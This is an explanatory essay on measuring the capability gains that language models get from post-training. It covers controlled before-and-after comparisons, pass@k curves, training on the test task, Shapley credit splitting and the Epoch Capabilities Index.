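# Measuring post-training gains and judging AI progress from developers' internal evaluations

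## What post-training is and what it means to measure its gains

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a great deal of it. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, which comes first and usually lasts longer, the model learns to predict the next piece of a document. Post-training is all the training that follows. It turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, follows instructions, writes working programs and carries out long tasks with software tools. A post-training gain is the improvement in the model's abilities from this later training. Such gains seem to account for much of the recent progress in AI, but outsiders find them hard to measure because the companies that train the strongest models keep many of the relevant versions, tests and scores private.

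### The stages of training

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pre-training as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), explains the arithmetic with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gives only 0.1, the error is about 2.30. The average of these errors over a whole text is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better.

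Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text. Asked for the capital of Peru, it may well produce more quiz questions, because quiz questions often follow one another on the web.

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on examples. People, or another model, write requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them by the same next-token prediction as before. Now it replies "Lima". Training on preferences comes next. In the recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022, people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model learned to produce answers that the second model scored highly. For example, if one answer to a medical question contains an invented dose and another states that the dose depends on the patient, and raters keep choosing the second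 kind, the model learns to write that kind more often. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the word "post-training" started at OpenAI and reached a wide public with GPT-4 in 2023, when the company said the process improved factuality and adherence to desired behaviour.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The most visible change is that the model works at length before it answers, trying a route, finding the mistake and trying another. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early product of this method. By the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the chart OpenAI released with it, a hundredfold increase in RL training raised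 the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from about 33% to about 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, because the chart has few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its computing axis. It adds that RL also lets a model do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of computing at the time of answering, largely because the trained model can make productive use of longer output.

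Real recipes are more complicated than this sequence. Lambert describes many rounds of new examples and new scoring, and says large-scale RL became central to the process with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. In 2026 several developers, beginning with Xiaomi, have trained a set of specialist models and then merged their skills into one model. The attempts have also become long. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with seven minutes and one turn for mathematics and science.

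How much of a developer's computing power goes into post-training is uncertain. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training shrinks from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a lower share for one complete pipeline, in which RL took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a fixed budget to spend on RL rises with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so the 55% may be right, but only the companies know the actual figure.

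### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a task suite is a collection of tests that evaluators score together. Models usually take these tests with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Raschka and many engineers call it a harness. Elicitation is a tester's effort to get the model's best performance through the choice of prompts, scaffold and computing budget. It can matter as much as training. On Ord's reading of the same o1 release, letting the model compute a hundred times longer on each problem raised its score from about 20% to about 80% with no further training. Comparing an old model on a small computing budget with a new one on a large budget therefore overstates the gain from training.

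A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. Saturation is an acute problem in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tests public ones for abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

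### Three questions that people run together

"How much has post-training improved AI?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one answer is often poor evidence for another.

**How much did one post-training run improve one model?** Answering this requires comparing the same model before and after the run. For example, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports Cognition's own figures for SWE-2, a programming model it made by giving more RL to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on the FrontierCode benchmark, from 68.5% to 73.0% on DeepSWE, and from 88.3% to 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the next model will have little room to improve. Kimi K3 had already been through extensive RL for programming, so these gains of about five points measure the effect of Cognition's additional RL, not of post-training as a whole.

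**How fast are a developer's models improving overall?** The answer covers a series of models over time and includes gains from every cause, such as larger pre-training runs, cleaner data, more RL and better scaffolds. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to compare the whole series, so analysts often use a capabilities index, which is a single number estimated statistically from scores on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. The rate of improvement is the number of index points gained per year, regardless of whether they came from pre-training or RL.

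OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 offer the clearest public evidence of how much of that speed comes from post-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone drove the gains for 18 months. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 fit this account. A table based on them in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but AECI scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Its pre-training run was about ten times the size of GPT-4's, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. RL was therefore associated with a gain of 22 points over GPT-4o, and heavier pre-training with a gain of ten.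 Some of the 22 points must come from o1 and o3 reasoning longer on each problem, which is a result of training but also uses more compute each time the model is run.

That answer does not hold for 2026. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code. Two METR researchers and a colleague fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, so it now falls as much in five months as it previously did in three years. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5,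 and that pre-training has since started to improve again. He also reports Ord's worry that the change in slope is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he grants that the test data are limited.

A model's gains may not divide into separate shares for pre-training and post-training. According to Raschka, pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. If so, the contributions multiply more than they add. For example, a new base model with the old post-training recipe might gain five index points, the old base model with a new recipe might also gain five, and the two changes together might gain fifteen. The extra five points could not be credited to either change alone. This example is invented, but an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a reason to expect similar cases: reasoning training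 would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, and became valuable only at the scale of GPT-4 and beyond.

A dispute of November 2026 shows how easily people confuse a developer's pace with its cause. METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and many readers attributed this to AI agents helping with the company's research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have been late in applying RL at large scale. OpenAI's trend on the ECI had roughly doubled in slope a single time, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both sides accept the measured pace. A late start on RL would speed up progress only once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating it, and the ECI alone can't show which of the two happened.

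### Who asks, and what stays inside the companies

Developers need to measure the gain from a single run early, because they use it to decide which tasks to include, how long to continue training, and when the next million GPU hours would do more good in pre-training. Evaluators such as METR care more about how quickly models improve, since a safety test that was adequate in spring may be out of date by autumn.

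How much of a model's capability comes from post-training matters to governments. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more pre-training leads to more capable AI. If later training supplies much of the capability, rules built on that assumption focus on the wrong stage. The issue arose again when Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss, alongside other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. As oaoage reports his argument, a cap on loss might push developers towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

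Forecasters want to know whether the current pace of progress will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post from early 2026, measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. That length had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months in the older trend. The post attributed the difference largely to the growth of RL and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of total compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that RL has now reached that point, but Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November. The forecast may yet come true. Faster progress in pre-training could be hiding a slowdown in what RL adds, and forecasters who see only the total improvement cannot check.

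The companies can check, at least in principle, because they have the versions that outsiders lack. Kaplan's charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic has released none of them and that the last scores well above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Intermediate versions are even harder for outsiders to see. METR published a chart of Anthropic's index with some models unnamed, and in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of these shared dates with public models. dprkay guessed that each pair were versions of one pre-trained model, 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. If the guess is right, which nobody outside the company can confirm, those gaps approximate the gain from a stretch of post-training.

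Private tests add to the problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including internal suites of AI research tasks. Part of the reason for withholding results is commercial. Pachocki admits that publishing loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. The company has nonetheless become more open, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its staff's use of coding agents, their experiments and an in-house version of the ECI. What remains hidden is not necessarily dramatic. In Lambert's interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain thought that internal teams might watch early signals, such as savings in pre-training compute, but doubted that they were seeing anything specific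 that would justify far greater alarm.

The most serious omission is probably the amount of compute used in each model's post-training. Epoch AI's essay on software progress concludes that there is too little public data on this to estimate a reliable trend. The main estimate its author knew of was Anthropic's, that efficiency triples each year, which the company called informal and published without any reasoning.

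## Separating the effect of post-training from other causes

To measure what a post-training run added, a tester gives the model the same tasks before and after the run and keeps everything else the same. If the score rises from 40% to 55%, the run added 15 points on those tasks. But a new release usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. It may have a different base model, a better scaffold, longer answers and more carefully written prompts, and any of these can change a score as much as the training did.

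### The controlled comparison

The tester first chooses a baseline, the version to compare against. For the effect of post-training as a whole, the baseline is the base model. For the effect of one stage, it is the version that entered that stage. Cognition's comparison with Kimi K3 therefore measured only the RL that Cognition added. It is easy to pick the wrong file as the baseline. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between models, traces the ancestry of 21 released versions in seven families. In one family, InternLM2, the fine-tuned version's parent is internlm2-base-7b, but the developers also published internlm2-7b, which looks like the parent and has had extra pre-training. Subtracting internlm2-7b's score from the fine-tuned version's would mix the effect of fine-tuning with that of the extra pre-training.

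To isolate the effect of post-training, the models being compared must also share the same base model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two new models in this Swiss family of open models beat their predecessors on nearly every benchmark. But the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 4 trillion more tokens before its new post-training, so its improvement over Apertus 1.0 can't be attributed to post-training alone.

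Then the tester matches the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget. RL tends to make answers longer, so an equal number of attempts can use unequal amounts of compute. Suppose a base model writes 500 tokens per answer and succeeds 10% of the time, while its post-trained version writes 10,000 tokens per answer. The base model can make 20 attempts with the tokens used for one long answer, and its chance of at least one success is 88%. That figure overstates the base model's performance unless something can pick out the correct answer, so it is best to report the comparison both at equal attempts and at equal tokens.

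A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so to test it fairly, testers often put a few solved examples in the prompt. These make an answer in the right form the most likely continuation. Without them, part of the measured gain from post-training comes from the model learning how to answer. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Mathematics benchmarks often require the final answer in a box, and a strict marking program marks a correct answer wrong if it appears outside the box. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was right, and the base model's scores rose on every benchmark they used. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers can be checked and now dominates post-training.) They conclude that part of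 the gain from short reinforcement learning runs is better instruction following.

Finally, the tester compares the results task by task. If the number of solved tasks rises from 60 to 70 out of 100, the trained model may have gained 10 tasks and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 15. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends publishing the number of problems that the base model solved and the trained model failed to solve, because the trained model's overall score doesn't show these losses.

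### An early example: GPT-4 in 2024

METR followed most of this procedure in March 2024, when it had access to the GPT-4 base model. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, repairs to broken servers, research questions and rough numerical estimates. It ran successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task, and gave the base model a worked demonstration of agent behavior. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

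The base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on about 30%. METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25), roughly the gain it found when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR then tried to improve the June release's score by adding tools, rewriting prompts and training a second model to choose the best of eight candidate actions at each step. The score rose 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If METR had compared the base model in the simple scaffold with the June release in the elaborate one, it would have found a gain of 33 points and attributed the effect of its own engineering to OpenAI's post-training.

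The 26-point gap is probably too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought better ones would shrink the gap. For some task families, it had also tested an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo on a few of the tasks and kept the family only if the agent had some success. This tends to exaggerate differences between models of about that strength. The experiment also predates large-scale RL, so its figures can't be applied to current models. It remains relevant to safety testing because it shows that a test of a raw base model can badly understate what the same model will do after ordinary fine-tuning.

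### How the gain depends on the number of attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Take a task that the base model solves in 2% of attempts, and suppose post-training raises this to 50%.

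| Attempts | Before (2% per attempt) | After (50% per attempt) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 50.0% | 48 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% | 87 |
| 20 | 33.2% | nearly 100% | 67 |
| 100 | 86.7% | nearly 100% | 13 |

The same training run produces a measured gain of 48, 87 or 13 points, depending on how many attempts the tester allows. A company that reports the gain at five attempts and a critic who reports it at a hundred can therefore give different figures that are both correct.

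Testers do not know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@*k* from a sample. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain at least one success, or 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten attempts and two successes, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Substituting the observed success rate of 20% for *p* in the first formula gives 67%, but this method underestimates pass@*k* on average.

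A suite's pass@*k* is the average of pass@*k* across its tasks, so two models with the same single-attempt score can differ greatly at higher *k*. If one model solves each task on half its attempts, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%.

A base model can overtake its trained version in this way. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt. After training, the model solves 80 of them half the time and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per task, the trained model solves 40% of the tasks on average and the base model solves 2%. The two are level at about 80 attempts, and at 100 the base model leads by 87% to 80%.

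### Does reinforcement learning add ability or make it reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions trained with RL directly from those base models. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

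Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL for 450 steps. On held-out competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. The researchers concluded that this kind of RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

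Because a model given enough attempts can reach the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions. On AIME, it had valid reasoning for five of six, a very small sample. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the curves there looked similar. However, the programming and visual comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training, so they measure only the effect of additional RL.

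They also gave the base models no solved examples, to keep the prompts identical on both sides. Some of the gain at one attempt may therefore come from learning the expected form of an answer. The lack of examples also puts the base model at a disadvantage at 256 attempts, which makes its lead there harder to explain away. But the base model did not always lead. They trained it with six RL algorithms, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on the held-out problems. A clear loss relative to the base model appeared with further training.

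Chen and colleagues explain this loss as overtraining. In a typical run, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is at least one in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment on another 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, averaged over two benchmarks. When they trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

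They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number of previously solved problems were no longer solved, so the total fell. This shows that a falling total doesn't rule out new abilities. The result is weaker evidence that new abilities appeared, because a problem with a 0.2% chance of being solved per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The training method they built on this analysis scored within half a point of the base model at 256 attempts on three benchmarks. It clearly beat the base model only on AIME 2025, by 63.3% to 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

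*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) examines whether the loss is avoidable in principle, modeling RL as a process that shifts probability between strategies the model already has. Suppose 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 30% only by drawing a figure, and the right strategy always works. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a single-attempt score of 50%. Training it to use algebra 90% of the time raises the score to 66%, but success on the figure problems drops from 50% to 10%. With three attempts per problem, the old model solves 87.5% and the trained one 78%. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, every update that improves the single-attempt score must lower success on some problem. The loss can be avoided if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

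Liu's theorem explains well why the curves cross. But it can't settle whether RL creates new abilities, because the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, all of which the base model already uses.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might give a different result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that search a small collection of texts. On questions that need two linked searches (who directed a film, then that person's nationality), the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64 attempts (81 questions solved out of 100 against 77), the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. This is weak evidence, because the trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would give a split at least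 that uneven about one time in five. On mathematics problems without the search tool, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so changes of this size happen even without relevant training. The "base" was also an instruction-tuned model. The paper's analysis of how the agent improved found mostly a shift among strategies it already used, which is close to what Yue and colleagues had described.

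I think *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) best resolves the dispute, by modeling the chance of completing a long solution as the product of the chances of getting each step right. To use invented numbers, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step solution in about 1% of attempts and a 100-step solution about once in five billion. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the 20-step solution 67% of the time and the 100-step one 13% of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model can now complete a solution that no feasible number of attempts would have produced before, so for tasks that take hundreds of steps, greater reliability amounts to greater ability.

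Researchers still disagree about what RL changes inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed the model's final choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers work on both sides, including the claim that long enough training on unfamiliar tasks leads to new solutions. It describes a consensus that RL mainly sharpens performance on tasks where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its competence.

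Yue and colleagues seem to be largely right that the gain is in reliability for small models and short mathematical problems. Their result is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, whose developers spend far more on RL and train on much longer tasks. A tester who wants to know which kind of gain a run produced should publish the whole pass@*k* curve and lists of the problems the model newly solves and no longer solves.

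### Practice on the format of a test

Even a comparison that follows every step so far can mislead if one model was trained more on the kind of question in the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any of the actual questions. For example, a developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data, which is legitimate and common.

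They tested 56 base models of up to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is pre-training compute, *c* is the level of log compute at which models begin to beat chance, *r* is the score from guessing, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is *θ*, the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

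They corrected for this by giving every model the same practice. They fine-tuned all 56 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 worked mathematics problems, and then tested them again. On both benchmarks, the newer models' advantage fell to half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, presumably because they had already had such practice in pre-training.

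A further experiment makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when researchers scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with four lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Both versions required the same knowledge, so the lead came from skill with the format.

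Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and everyone took it up.

If developers put exam practice into pre-training, the base model already has part of what post-training used to add, so the gain from post-training looks smaller even though the finished model is just as good. A tester can correct for this within one model family by fine-tuning both the base model and the finished model on the same practice material. The remaining gap is the part of the gain that a short round of practice can't reproduce. The tester needs permission to fine-tune the models and a large supply of similar tasks, which are easy to find for multiple-choice questions but much harder to find for software projects that take a day.

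### Dividing credit between the base model and the recipe

Since a new base model and a new recipe can add more together than separately, the recipe's share of a joint gain depends on how one counts. Suppose the four possible combinations get these scores:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old base model** | 30 | 42 |
| **New base model** | 45 | 65 |

The total improvement is 35 points. The new recipe adds 12 points on the old base model (42 − 30) and 20 on the new one (65 − 45). The new base model adds 15 points with the old recipe (45 − 30) and 23 with the new one (65 − 42). Crediting each change with what it adds on its own gives a sum of 27 points, 8 short of the total. Crediting each with what it adds on top of the other gives 43, which is 8 too many.

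A common solution is to average each change's contribution over the possible orders, and game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The recipe then gets 16 points and the base model 19, for a total of 35. This is a fair convention for splitting a total, but the shares don't help with practical decisions. A developer who already has the new base model and is deciding whether the new recipe is worth its cost needs the 20-point figure. Someone who wants to know what the recipe would do for an older model that is already public needs the 12-point figure.

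Part of the problem comes from measuring gains in points. The new recipe multiplies the score by 1.40 on the old base model and by 1.44 on the new one, so the order hardly matters when gains are measured as ratios. Other scales give other answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement.

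This calculation requires scores for all four combinations of base model and post-training recipe. A developer normally has two of them, old with old and new with new, because those are the models it released. To get the other two, it must run the new recipe on an outdated base model and the old recipe on the new one. If the scaffold is included as a third element, there are eight combinations to score and six possible orders in which to make the changes. An outsider who sees only the scores of 30 and 65 knows that the total gain was 35 points, but cannot divide it between the base model and post-training.

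### What outsiders can measure on open models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the developer publishes both the base model and the post-trained one, outsiders can run the controlled comparison themselves. They usually cannot do this with closed models, because the companies sell access only to finished models, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between those models. For this reason, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which tests whether post-training leads models to invent more references, uses open models for its main tests.

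DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, was an important early case in which the effect of RL could be isolated. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples, and the weights of both models were public, so the difference between them is the effect of RL alone. The better-known R1 also learned from written examples, which mixes the effects of RL and fine-tuning. Many open projects copied the "zero" design, and Yue and colleagues relied on the resulting models for their mathematics experiments.

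Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released in October 2026, allows a finer comparison. Its developers published five versions of the smaller model: the base model and the versions after fine-tuning on examples, after RL, after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and after a final alignment stage. They also released the training data and testing code. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same tests on all five versions and see at which stage each gain or loss arose.

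Even when comparing versions of the same model, a tester can mistake a difference in settings for an effect of training. Apertus has an optional thinking mode, which users switch on with each request and which doesn't change the weights. Xu and colleagues report that it adds up to 20 points in mathematical reasoning on the smaller model. A tester who runs one version without thinking mode and the next with it could attribute that gain to the training stage between them.

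The gain from a stage also depends on what came before it. Apertus does RL before DPO, whereas OLMo 2, an American family of fully open models, does DPO before RL. If DPO added three points in one family and one point in the other, that would not show that one team did it better. The newer OLMo 3 comes closer to a proper experiment because it has three lines of post-training that start from the same base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with RL alone. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows changes through the stages of several open models, uses all three. They fill in one row of the credit table with three recipes, but the other rows would need other base models.

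Such results apply most directly to models of modest size. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights, and the strongest models are closed. If post-training adds more to a better base model, as in the invented table, gains measured on 8-billion-parameter models will understate what the same methods add to frontier models.

Publishing every version of a model is also not enough if the versions are scored on different tests. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model released with versions from every major stage of training. It gives an average of 76.7 for the base model and 73.2 for the final one. The 3.5-point difference doesn't measure the effect of post-training, because the base average comes from a suite of pre-training benchmarks and the final average from a suite of post-training benchmarks.

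## Putting gains on different tasks on one scale

Cognition's RL run raised Kimi K3's score by 4.5 points on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the two gains are hard to compare. The run cut failures by about 14% on DeepSWE and about 38% on Terminal-Bench, where the old model already scored near the maximum. To get a single figure for the whole suite, analysts have to decide how much a point on one test is worth on another. They mostly do this with a plain average, a capabilities index, a time horizon or a compute-equivalent gain.

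### The plain average

The simplest summary is the average score across all the tests, which anyone can recompute without a statistical model. If every model takes every test, the average also loses little information about which model is better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that the total number of correct answers then typically correlates above 0.9 with the ability estimated by a more elaborate method. For comparing one model before and after a training run, the average score on a fixed set of tests is often good enough.

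But the average depends on which tests are in the suite. Suppose a run adds 20 points on every programming test and nothing on tests of knowledge. The average rises by 10 points if half the tests are programming tests, by 16 if eight in ten are, and by 4 if two in ten are. The mix can even change which of two models is ahead. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives rough figures for two Google models on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems sorted into tiers. The first model solved about 40% of the problems in the easier tiers and 20% in the hardest, and the second solved about 60% and 5%. The second model has the higher average unless the hardest tier makes up more than 57% of the suite.

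The average also flattens as models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If testers replace the old tests with harder ones, the average drops even though no model has become worse, and scores from different years are no longer comparable. A single test with a very wide range of difficulty only partly helps. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test has few questions at any given level, so its results are noisy, while a test with questions of similar difficulty is precise over a narrow range and useless outside it.

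### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI links tests of different difficulty, so that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can have a place on the same scale even if they share no useful benchmark. The method behind it, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

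score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

Take two benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, one with a difficulty of 140 and the other with a difficulty of 165.

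| Model's ability | Expected score at difficulty 140 | Expected score at difficulty 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 8% |
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
| 160 | 88% | 38% |
| 170 | 95% | 62% |

Each row adds 10 points of ability. On the easier benchmark, the gains shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7, so someone who looked only at that column might think progress was slowing. On the harder benchmark, the gains grow from about 11 points to about 24, which looks like acceleration.

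Real benchmarks also differ in slope. Epoch compares WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement would therefore look more than twice as large in a press release that reported the ARC-AGI scores.

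#### How Epoch fits and anchors the index

Epoch estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. This works because many models take overlapping sets of tests. Suppose, again with slopes of 0.1, that model A scores 73% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. A's ability is then 10 points above test 1's difficulty and 10 points below test 2's, so test 2 is 20 points harder. If model B takes only test 2 and scores 50%, its ability is 10 points higher than A's, and it should score about 88% on test 1.

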